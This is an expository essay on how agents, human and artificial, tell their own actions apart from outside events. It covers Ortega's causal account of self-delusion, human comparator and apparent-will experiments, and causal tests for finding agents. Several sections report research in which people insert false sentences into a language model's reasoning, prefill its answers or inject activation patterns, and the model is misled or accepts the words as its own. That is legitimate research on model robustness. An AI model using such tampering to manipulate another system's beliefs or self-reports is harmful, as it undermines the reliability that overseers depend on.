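The deluded program makes the same mistake as the visitor with the match and the thermometer. The confounder is the prize's position, which affects both which box the expert opens and what is in it. If the program could see where the prize was, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer, because its choice would give it no further evidence about θ. Newcomb's problem is harder because the predictor's record is about people who choose as the woman does, whereas the expert's success isn't evidence of how well a program that guesses will do.

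### Learning only from effects

After opening a box, the program observes its contents, o. It can update its beliefs about θ in two ways, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would do a if θ were true. The second formula treats the action as an intervention and drops this term, because the program did not choose as the expert would have. It keeps the last term, so the program still learns from the result of its action. If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the second formula gives probability 1 to the prize being in box 2. The first formula gives zero for both positions, because the program had already ruled out finding a frog.

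For a longer series of actions and observations, the general rule is to draw the next action from

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t)

In other words, the program conditions on everything it has observed and intervenes on everything it has done.

This rule yields Thompson sampling, a well-known method for choosing between options of uncertain value. The probability of an action is

P(a) = Σ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

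where the sum is over all values of θ. One can draw an action from this distribution in two steps, by first picking a value of θ at random according to one's current beliefs and then doing what the expert would do if that value were correct. Under the general rule, only observations change those beliefs. The program therefore tries many things while it is uncertain, and settles down as the results come in.

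Ortega and colleagues compared the two ways of updating using five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. An expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a program that has learned all this, but does not know which machine is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is best to a third (0.25 / 0.75). But if the program conditions on its own play, the play multiplies those odds by six (0.6 / 0.1). Together these updates double the odds, so the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after a loss. If the program treats its play as an intervention, only the loss counts and the probability falls to 1/13.

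In three runs of twenty rounds each, the conditioning program settled on the best machine once and on a worse one twice. In one run it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, though it won only five times. Over three runs, the intervening program played the best machine in 14 of its last 15 rounds. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a conditioning program can get stuck.

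Applying the rule requires information about what causes what. Suppose a stagehand waits to see which box the expert chooses and then slips the prize into it. The records would look the same as before, with a prize every time. But now the choice determines where the prize is, so P(prize | do(a)) = 1 and certainty is justified. The records alone are not enough to distinguish this case from the earlier one.

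### A visitor and a barometer

Acting can help someone discover causal structure. Ortega (2014) used an example of this in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, an essay on what it is to be a subject. He took from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan the idea that people are not born as unified subjects but gradually learn to separate themselves from the world. Ortega argued that ordinary probability theory describes a subject who only watches, and that a subject who also acts needs interventions, which "tag" certain events as her own. He compared this to the immune system, which must keep distinguishing the body from foreign matter. He thought that without such tags a person would have no sense of unity or agency.

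In his example, an extraterrestrial visitor finds that rain usually goes with a high barometer reading and sunshine with a low one. (These are Ortega's labels. On Earth, a falling barometer is the sign of bad weather.) She gives equal probability to two hypotheses:

- H1: the weather controls the barometer.
- H2: the barometer controls the weather.

Ortega's results imply that, when nobody interferes, it rains on half of all days but on only a quarter of the days with a low reading. Both hypotheses predict this, so the probability of H1 stays at 1/2 if the visitor sees a low reading and then rain.

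Now suppose she sets the barometer to low herself. This alone tells her nothing about which hypothesis is true. But the two hypotheses now make different predictions about the weather. If the weather controls the barometer, her act makes no difference to the chance of rain, which is 1/2. If the barometer controls the weather, the chance is 1/4. When she looks up and sees rain,

P(H1 | do(low), rain) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3

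If she had seen sunshine instead, the probability of H1 would have fallen to 2/5.

No single causal graph can represent the visitor's problem, because she doesn't know which way the arrow between the weather and the reading points. Ortega used a branching tree instead. The first fork determines which hypothesis is true, and later forks determine the weather and the reading in the order that the hypothesis requires. To intervene, the visitor gives "low" a probability of 1 at every fork that determines the reading, and leaves the probabilities at the other forks unchanged.

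She saw the same reading and the same weather in both cases, but learned something only in the second. If she had set the barometer and then forgotten doing so, she would have stayed at 1/2.

### Training on one's own outputs

Language models learn mainly from text, which leaves out much of what its writers knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to say who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the conversation, and the model continues as if it were true, because people who made such claims in the training data had usually looked them up. The error matters less if the conversation also contains good evidence about the author, such as the paper's title page.

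Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy they called counterfactual teaching. The program picks an action, then an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what she would have done at that point. Training moves the program's probabilities towards the expert's answer, but the round continues from the program's own action. Because the program chose its past actions without knowing the hidden facts, those actions carry no information about the facts, and the program learns not to treat them as evidence.

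Recordings of an expert cannot replace this teacher. If the program opens box 2 in a round where the expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 first cannot fill this gap, because it comes from a round in which the prize was in box 2. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning to act from recordings alone an open problem.

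Douglas and colleagues showed that a program can also escape self-delusion by training on the results of its own actions. In their example, an expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, so she always makes a profit. A program that imitates her without this information buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way. Half of its trades lose money, so when it trains on them, its estimate of P(profit | buy) falls to 1/2. This equals P(profit | do(buy)), so ordinary conditioning now gives the right answer.

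A program can also wrongly infer what kind of agent is acting. Douglas and colleagues described a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time whatever she does next, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners start with a diamond, because most players who start with one choose a heart later. A program that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more. It makes its first choice as if a random player would make the other two. If it repeatedly trains on the winning games from its own play, its chance of starting with a diamond rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

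Douglas and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, repeated retraining removes self-delusion and leads to the best policy in the limit. They also found improvements in small models playing simple games. Developers of AI assistants similarly use reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's own outputs and so makes similar ones more likely. However, while the stock market exposes a bad guess, a human rater who doesn't know who wrote the paper may reward a confident answer about Maxwell. The proof therefore does not settle whether today's models still treat their own outputs as evidence.

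### Whether trained models still trust their own outputs

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how models react to their own mistakes. The researchers gave each model a list of words with assigned numbers, then named words one at a time and asked the model to keep a running total. They then replaced some of its earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. Very large models were almost perfect when the history was correct, but they also got worse as errors were added.

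Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggested that the training may have made the models aim at success instead of continuing the earlier pattern. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each answer afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. This second explanation is plausible because deleting the history also helped models that did not reason first. If it is right, the reasoning models avoided the error by ignoring their past outputs, and they might still misinterpret those outputs on a task that required looking back.

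*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. Models chose between two latitudes for a city, sometimes received advice, and then answered again. They could see their first answer in only some trials. That answer contained no information about the city that the model couldn't get from the question, so a model that treated its own outputs as interventions should have changed its mind equally often whether or not it could see the answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its mind 32.5 per cent of the time when its answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, so consistency alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, showed the same bias.

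The bias was much weaker when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another model. The models therefore treated their own answers differently, but gave them extra weight when they should have given them none.

Other experiments do not separate a model's outputs from other text so clearly. According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), when seven openly available models answered multiple-choice questions wrongly, more than 75 per cent of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. But some of those mistakes came from the user, and a model can reasonably treat a user's answer as evidence.

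Training a model to reason before it answers does not always protect it from being misled by its own text. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that large reasoning models were almost perfect at recognising irrelevant thoughts but recovered poorly when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added one sentence to a model's reasoning, which claimed that a second look at a grid showed that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model changed its preferred move in every case where it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

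It is less clear that these models made a mistake. Ortega and colleagues' rule suits an ideal reasoner, who draws every conclusion from her observations at once and so learns nothing from rereading her notes. A real model can do only a limited amount of computation before each word, and uses its earlier text much as a person uses scratch paper. If it has just multiplied 17 by 23 and written 391, it should rely on that result, but it should not rely in the same way on "Maxwell" if it wrote the name only because it had to write something. A sentence that someone inserts into its reasoning looks like the result of a calculation, so the model may trust it because relying on earlier results is usually useful. The experiment with latitudes is better evidence of self-delusion because the first answer came without written reasoning.

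A model has to recognise its own outputs before it can discount them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models are more certain of the next word when reading their own text than when reading another model's. In one family of models, this difference was essentially absent before the models learned to act as assistants, appeared when they trained on example answers, and grew with reinforcement learning. The greater certainty could be about what the model will write next or about whether the text is true. A writer who has settled on a plan can rightly be surer of what she will write next, but the plan gives her no reason to be surer that what she writes is true.

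### Which events are the system's own

The general rule specifies how to treat one's own actions, but not how to identify them. In counterfactual teaching, the designer settles this in advance, because the training procedure records which symbols the program chose. In his essay, Ortega had left open what criterion a subject uses to decide that an event is her own action, and whether she has to learn that criterion from experience.

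Ortega saw why the visitor's probabilities alone might not answer this. After she sets the barometer, she treats its reading as independent of the weather, but a broken barometer's reading would also be independent of the weather. She gave "low" a probability of 1/2 before acting and gives it 1 afterwards, and her new probabilities do not preserve the old ones for comparison. Ortega thought she could classify an event with certainty only if she had no competing explanation of it.

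He also wrote that the subject tags an event whenever she sees it as coming from herself. The tag therefore records a judgement she has already made. It explains how the judgement should change her other beliefs, but not how she reached it.

A robot's designer can separate the robot's actions from its observations by counting whatever it sends to its motors as actions. The brain seems to do something similar by sending its senses a copy of each motor command. In a conversation with a language model, markers show which turns belong to the model, but whoever controls the text can put other words inside those turns, as Sinha and colleagues did. Suppose the model wrongly names Maxwell as an author, and an editor replaces his name with the correct one. A model that treated everything in its own turns as interventions would ignore the correction as evidence, along with its own guesses. To learn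 from the new name, the model would have to detect that someone else had written it.

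## How people and language models recognise actions as their own

People also have to distinguish what they do from what happens to them. When a woman looks across a room, its image slides across her retinas, but the room looks still. If she closes one eye and gently presses the side of the other with a finger, the image slides in much the same way, but the room seems to jump. Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physicist, traced the difference to the brain's commands to the eye muscles. The brain could allow for the effects of the movement it had commanded, but it had sent no such command when the finger moved the eye.

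### The comparator model

In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt developed this idea into what psychologists now call the comparator model. When a woman raises her arm, it works as follows:

1. Her brain sends a motor command to the muscles of her arm.
2. A copy of the command goes to circuits that predict the effects of movements.
3. These circuits predict what she is about to feel and see, such as the pull of her muscles and the sight of her hand going up.
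4. Her arm moves, and signals from her muscles, skin and eyes reach her brain.
5. Another circuit, the comparator, subtracts the predicted sensation from the actual one.
6. If little is left over, the sensation feels weaker and she experiences the movement as her own. If a lot is left over, she experiences it as something that happened to her.

When a doctor raises a patient's arm with a wire, the patient issues no motor command, so there is no copy of a command from which to predict what she will feel. With no prediction to subtract, all of the sensation remains.

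The copy resembles the tag that Ortega thought a subject must put on her own actions. But it is a physical signal that branches off from the command, so the brain does not first have to work out whose action it was. The copy also carries no information about what caused the command. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating part of the parietal cortex made patients want to move a limb, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved it, although their muscles stayed still. Stimulating the premotor cortex made their limbs move, but they denied having moved. The experience of acting therefore seems to depend more on signals that normally come before a movement than on the movement itself.

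The model also explains why people can hardly tickle themselves. In 1999 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert asked people to move a robotic arm with their left hand, while a second robot copied the movement and stroked their right palm with a piece of foam. This felt less ticklish than the same stroke from a robot moving on its own. The stroke felt more ticklish when the researchers delayed it by 100 or 200 milliseconds, or rotated its direction by up to 90 degrees. The participant's left hand still caused the delayed and rotated strokes, so the comparison must detect whether a sensation fits a prediction, not causation itself. Such a fit is usually good evidence that one caused the sensation.

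### Delusions of control

Some people with schizophrenia say that another person or force is moving their limbs. Frith proposed that these patients act on their own intentions but cannot properly predict the results, so their movements feel as if they came from outside. Wegner and Wheatley's *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) describes a 1989 study by Frith and John Done, in which patients with such experiences were worse than other patients at correcting their errors in a video game when they could not see their movements. In 2000 Blakemore and colleagues found that patients who heard voices or felt controlled rated their own touch about as ticklish as an experimenter's, whereas other patients and healthy people rated their own touch as less ticklish.

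These results are consistent with a fault in prediction, but such a fault does not explain the whole delusion. Healthy people's movements often differ from what they expected, as when they lift a suitcase that turns out to be empty, but they do not conclude that a stranger moved their arm. People can also correct an error in their movement without noticing it. In 1998 Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to draw straight lines with a hidden hand while a computer bent the line on the screen. The participants moved their hands sideways to compensate, but most thought their hands had gone straight.

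In 2008, Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen distinguished the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling may come from a comparator, a mechanism that compares predicted and actual sensations, while the judgement also draws on what a person believes about the situation. A patient's delusion that someone else controls their actions is a judgement. A faulty prediction might explain why the patient's arm feels strange, but something else must explain why they blame a particular neighbour.

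### Inferring that a thought caused an act

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued that people infer that they willed an act much as they infer that one billiard ball moved another. According to Wegner and Wheatley, a person feels that her thought caused an act when three conditions hold:

- *Priority*: she has the thought shortly before the act.
- *Consistency*: the thought matches the act.
- *Exclusivity*: she notices no other likely cause.

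Someone in a park on a windless day might think that a certain branch is about to move, and then see it move. If this kept happening, she would start to feel that she was moving the branch. She would not feel this if the branch moved before she thought of it, if a different branch moved, or if she saw a lumberjack pulling it. A comparator could not produce this feeling, because she sends no motor commands to the branch.

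The conditions also explain some cases in which people act without feeling that they do. A dowser tilts a forked stick with slight movements of his wrists. The stick's motion is hard to relate to those movements, so he finds no earlier thought that matches it and credits hidden water with the motion. Exclusivity can also fail, as in an experiment by Wegner and Valerie Fuller. They asked students to rest their fingers on two answer keys, beneath another person's fingers, and to press the keys on her behalf by sensing her muscle movements. The students heard easy questions and thought that she heard them too, but she was working for the experimenters and heard nothing. The students answered 87 per cent correctly, yet credited her with 37 per cent of the influence on the answers.

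Wegner and Wheatley's main experiment tested the opposite error, in which people feel that they did something that someone else did. Each of 51 students sat opposite a supposed fellow student who was secretly helping the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved a cursor together around a picture of about 50 small objects. Every 30 seconds or so, the student heard music through headphones and had to help stop the cursor while the music played. The student believed that the helper heard music too, but the helper heard only instructions. The student then rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

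On four trials, these instructions told the helper to force the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students gave higher ratings of intention when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came much earlier or just afterwards. On average, they rated the forced stops at 52, close to the 56 they gave when the helper let them do as they liked.

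Hearing "swan" might have made students steer towards the swan, in which case they would have been partly right. The researchers checked this on the trials without a forced stop. Students stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object they had just heard named and 7.83 centimetres from an object when the word had named something else, which is not a significant difference.

The experiment provides weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The helper often could not force a stop because the cursor was too far away, so each timing had only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four timings. The effect of timing was only just statistically significant (F = 5.00, p < 0.05). The students were also moving the mouse on every trial, and both ends of the rating scale implied that they had some part in the stop. A rating of 52 may therefore mean "we did that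 together", which is close to the truth. The experiment supports the claim that an earlier thought can make people overestimate their part in a joint action.

### Whether conscious thoughts cause actions

Wegner and Wheatley drew a much stronger conclusion. They wrote that unconscious mechanisms produce both the thought and the action, and that we are wrong to believe our conscious thoughts cause our actions. On their view, the unconscious mechanism is a confounder, and the thought precedes the action without causing it, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing the storm.

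Their evidence does not establish this. If people sometimes feel that they caused a stop when they did not, the feeling is fallible. That does not mean it is always wrong, just as optical illusions do not show that nobody ever sees what is there. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, since it allows that thoughts may have "deep, important, and unconscious causal connections to our actions", and that the feeling of will can indicate that the mind is causing an action. Wegner later put the claim more carefully in *The mind's best trick*, saying that experiences of will frequently depart from the actual causal processes.

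Testing whether thoughts cause actions requires changing the thoughts and seeing whether the actions change. The headphones did this in a small way, and hearing "swan" did not bring students closer to the swan. But hearing a word is not the same as intending to act on it. Peter Gollwitzer and others have asked randomly chosen people to form a specific plan, such as to do a task when a certain situation arises. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 review of 94 tests found that such plans made people considerably more likely to reach their goals. Wegner and Wheatley cite Gollwitzer's suggestion that people may carry out these plans automatically, without any feeling of will. If so, a conscious plan can lead to an action even when the person does not feel it doing so. A follower of Kim can still say that only the neurons realising the plan caused the action, but that argument does not affect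 whether the feeling of will is reliable.

### The time between an act and its effect

Because ratings of intention are easy to influence, many researchers have looked for a less direct measure. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras proposed one in 2002. People watched a fast clock hand and reported where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. The researchers compared their reports when each event occurred alone with their reports when the tone came 250 milliseconds after the key press. In other trials, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the person's finger twitch before the tone, or the magnetic coil only clicked. The reported times shifted as follows:

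| First event | Shift of the first event | Shift of the tone | Change in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Twitch caused by the pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without a twitch | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

A voluntary act and its effect thus seemed closer together in time, while a twitch and a tone seemed further apart. Haggard and his colleagues called the apparent shortening in the voluntary case intentional binding, and other researchers began to use it as a measure of the sense of agency.

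However, the voluntary press was intentional and also caused the tone, whereas the apparatus produced both the twitch and the tone that followed it. Marc Buehner separated intention from causation in 2012 by having a machine press the button in some trials. Whether they or the machine had pressed the button, people expected the resulting flash of light too early, compared with a flash that merely followed another signal. He concluded that the shortening comes from believing that one event causes another, and that intentional action is a special case.

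In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people saw and when they saw it. The interval between a button press and its outcome seemed equally shortened whether people pressed a virtual button or passively watched a virtual hand press it. By contrast, Emilie Caspar and colleagues found in 2016 that people judged the interval between a key press and a tone to be longer when an experimenter had ordered them to harm someone than when they had chosen to. The press caused the tone in both cases, so causation alone does not explain the difference, though the stress of being ordered to do harm might. On balance, a shortened interval is poor evidence that someone feels like an agent. A difference in the perceived interval between two equally predictable and equally effective acts would be better evidence, but few studies have compared such acts.

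Buehner's result may also count against the view that people experience causation only by projecting their own agency, since on that view one might expect a machine's button press to affect them less. But his participants were adults who already knew what buttons do, so they may still have first learned about causes by acting.

### A word the model did not choose

A language model faces a version of this problem when someone else writes part of its answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models usually called it an accident.

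For each piece of text, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers, and later computations can use the activations from earlier text. To find a pattern of activations for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when he asked it to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations when he asked about other words. He added this pattern to the model's activations for the original sentence, which came before the inserted answer. The model then tended to accept "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

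Lindsey tried this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, under three conditions: no added pattern, a pattern for the inserted word, and a pattern for some other word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the matching pattern made the model disown the inserted word significantly less often, but only when he added it to layers slightly past the middle. Adding the same pattern after the inserted word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop, and many of the other models showed some. The paper's figure of about 20 per cent comes from a separate experiment, in which Opus 4.1 and 4 had to detect that someone had added a pattern and name the concept.

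Lindsey proposes that the model compares its answer with a record of what it had been about to say. But the added pattern might also have changed how the model understood the sentence. Suppose a man misreads a sentence about a painting as being about a bakery. If someone later tells him that he answered "bread", he may accept this because it is what he would have said, without remembering any intention. Lindsey checked that models could still copy the sentence correctly, which counts against outright misreading, but a model could copy every word and still associate the sentence with bread. He allows that the model may be recalling an intention, working out the likely answer again, or doing something in between. He used only one or a few wordings for each experiment, and models never encounter added patterns in ordinary use.

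### Follow-up studies

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights are public. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. Sometimes they started its answer with "Haggis is", and afterwards they asked the model whether someone had done so. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those for a request to describe haggis. Before the swap, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99, across five topics, that someone else had begun its answer. The swap reduced this to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, a swap could make it wrongly report interference for all eight topics tested.

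This confirms that the verdict depends on stored activations from before the answer. But activations for "Describe haggis" presumably also carry information about what the user asked for. A model that checked its answer against the request rather than an intention would give the same verdicts. The test was also not fully independent, since Lindsey took part in both studies.

Most of the other work in 2026 concerned the experiment on detecting added patterns. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected the patterns at moderate rates, with no false alarms, across varied prompts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the detection in large open models, which often could not identify the concept and guessed common, concrete words instead.

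Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may only notice that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both passed a version of the original test, but both often reported these trials as tampering with their activations. Even when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, the models could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection, and they did not test the inserted-word experiment. The results of that experiment partly answer their criticism, because adding the pattern for a random word did not have the same effect as adding the matching one. So the model was sensitive to whether the earlier pattern fitted the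 answer, and not just to whether something odd had happened.

### Recognising whole texts

The evidence is mixed on whether language models can later recognise their own writing, as one might expect if they keep some record of what they meant to write. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies in which models recognised their own text more often than chance, and a third, *Know Thyself?* (2025), in which ten models mostly failed. When asked whether they had written a text, most of the ten scored below 90 per cent, which a model would get by always answering no if each had written a tenth of the texts. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than guess. Some of this may reflect reluctance to claim authorship, since most models tended to answer no whatever they were reading.

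A model can also treat its own text differently without being able to say that it wrote it. For example, chat models are more certain of the next word when the text is their own. G. and Lindsey found that this effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. They traced part of it to an internal measure of surprise, meaning how unlikely the model had predicted each word to be. Artificially raising this measure made the model less certain of what came next. But when they changed only the part of the activations related to surprise and uncertainty, the model's judgement of whether someone else had written the start of its answer stayed the same. So being more certain about its own text and being able to say whether it wrote it work separately, somewhat as Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants corrected their hand movements without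 knowing it.

### How far the parallel with the comparator goes

The inserted-word experiment resembles the comparator model in that changing what precedes an output can change whether the system treats the output as its own. After Desmurget stimulated an intention to move, his patients said they had moved when they had not. Similarly, Opus 4.1 treated a word it had not chosen as its own after Lindsey added the matching concept.

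The comparison also happens at a different time. A brain predicts the result of a movement and checks the prediction during the movement, whereas the model seems to make the comparison only when someone asks. In G. and Lindsey's test, the swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model's measure of surprise is closer to a comparator because it operates as each word arrives, but it responds to any predictable text, whoever wrote it.

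Unlike a person, a standard language model has no copy of the command behind its action. It computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate step picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then reads the chosen word exactly as it would if a person had typed it, because the same text produces the same activations. It can therefore detect an inserted word only if the word was unlikely. If an editor inserted "Maxwell" where the model was about to write "Maxwell" anyway, the model could not detect the insertion.

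Chance can also produce the opposite error. If the model gives "bread" a probability of one in a hundred, it will occasionally pick "bread" and may then disown it as an accident. People do something similar when they make a slip of the tongue and say they didn't mean it. By Davidson's criterion, saying the wrong word is still the speaker's action if she was intentionally saying something. It is less clear what would correspond to that intention in the model, because the same computation gave some probability to every word it might have written.

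These experiments also do not show that a model has a sense of agency, which is an experience. Lindsey claims only a functional and unreliable kind of self-awareness. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that even a reliable report would not make an answer the model's own in the way that a promise is a person's own. He thinks this kind of ownership requires a place in a practice where others can challenge speakers and hold them to what they said. On his view, no experiment on a model's activations could settle whether a model owns its answers, because that depends on its relationship to people. The inserted-word experiment shows only what causes a model to claim or disown a word.

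## Finding agents and intentions by causal experiment

Besides asking a system about its actions, we can study its agency by changing the effects of its behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Davidson looked for an action's cause in a desire and a belief, whereas this test concerns how behaviour depends on its consequences.

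### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese in the right square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left one. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

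going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so it goes right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two figures change places, and a mouse that has learned this goes left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again.

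The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has formed its habits, the mouse will still go right, but this isn't evidence that it lacks agency. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish between setting a variable once and changing the rule that governs it. To change a rule, the experimenter might make the same change in every round until the mouse's behaviour settles.

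A mechanised causal graph represents both kinds of change. The ordinary part of the graph is

D → X → U

where D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is where it ends up and U is whether it gets the cheese. The mechanised graph adds a node for the rule behind each variable. M_D is the mouse's policy, M_X is how slippery the ice is and M_U is where the cheese usually lies. Each rule has an arrow to its own variable. There are also arrows from M_X to M_D and from M_U to M_D, because the mouse's policy depends on the ice and on the cheese.

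These last two arrows make the mouse special. Causal modellers often assume that changing one rule in a system leaves the others unchanged, which is reasonable for most physical processes but not for an agent's policy. No later event causes an earlier one here, although the arrows seem to run backwards because the mouse reaches the cheese after it moves. The mouse moves according to what it has learned from previous rounds about what usually happens.

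### The steps of the search

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding agents in a system when nobody has said in advance which variables are decisions:

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of nodes, hold all the others fixed, change the first and see whether the second changes.
2. Take each arrow from one rule to another. Disconnect the first rule's variable from everything it affects, then change the first rule. Check that the second rule still responds.
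3. Now disconnect the second rule's variable from everything it affects, and change the first rule again. Check that the second rule no longer responds.
4. Call an arrow terminal if it passes both checks. The variable at its far end is a decision, and the variable it starts from is a utility, something the agent wants for its own sake.
5. Treat decisions and utilities that terminal arrows link together as belonging to one agent.

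The arrow from M_U to M_D passes. The cheese affects nothing else in the model, so step 2 has nothing to disconnect. In step 3, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, so it has no reason to adjust its policy. The arrow from M_X to M_D fails in step 2, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese. The procedure therefore classifies the direction as the mouse's decision, the cheese as what it wants, and the mouse's position as only a means.

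Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. Two are especially demanding. Every agent must do the best it can for itself after every change, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way she likes. The agents must also know about these changes. The theorem therefore applies to systems that already consist of ideal agents and ordinary variables. It guarantees that the procedure will tell these apart, but not that everything that passes the test in systems that violate the assumptions should be called an agent.

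### Rocks, thermostats and language models

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any agent could. But it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

A thermostat on its own is not an agent either. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. However, if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy cannot adapt once training is over. The animats that Juel and colleagues analysed would likewise count as agents only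 together with the evolutionary process that produced them.

A language model's weights are also fixed once training ends, but its behaviour can change with its input. If a user tells a model that two buttons have swapped functions, it may press the other one. On these grounds, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes GPT-4 as arguably close to a system that adapts well to any change.

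Whether such a model meets the definition depends on what we call its policy. If we mean the complete rule that gives a reply to every possible conversation, the policy never changes, and the news about the buttons is just another observation. The policy does change if we mean how the model behaves for the rest of this conversation. We could describe the mouse in both ways too, since the rule by which it learns from earlier rounds may stay the same all its life. So if a fixed way of learning disqualifies the model, it also disqualifies the mouse.

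It seems fair to count a model as an agent in this sense, within a conversation, if it reliably adapts to changes in what its actions do. To test this, the experimenter should swap the buttons and let the model find out, because a model that is told about a change might respond the same way to a false announcement. One successful adaptation is not much evidence, since an engineer could give a thermostat an extra sensor that reverses its switch whenever the heater starts to cool the room. This sort of agency is a matter of degree because it depends on how many kinds of change a system can adapt to.

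The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as what the mouse wants. If she leaves out a decision, it labels the decision's effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on this choice, so an observer again partly determines where the agent is.

The procedure can also miscount agents. In one example, a robot helps a person and shares her goal, but has to learn the goal by watching her. Because the person and the robot both make decisions that serve the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. Functional decision theorists treat two people who reason alike as one chooser, but a shared goal is a much weaker basis for doing so, since the person and the robot know different things and may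 reason differently.

### Incentives and wrongly drawn agents

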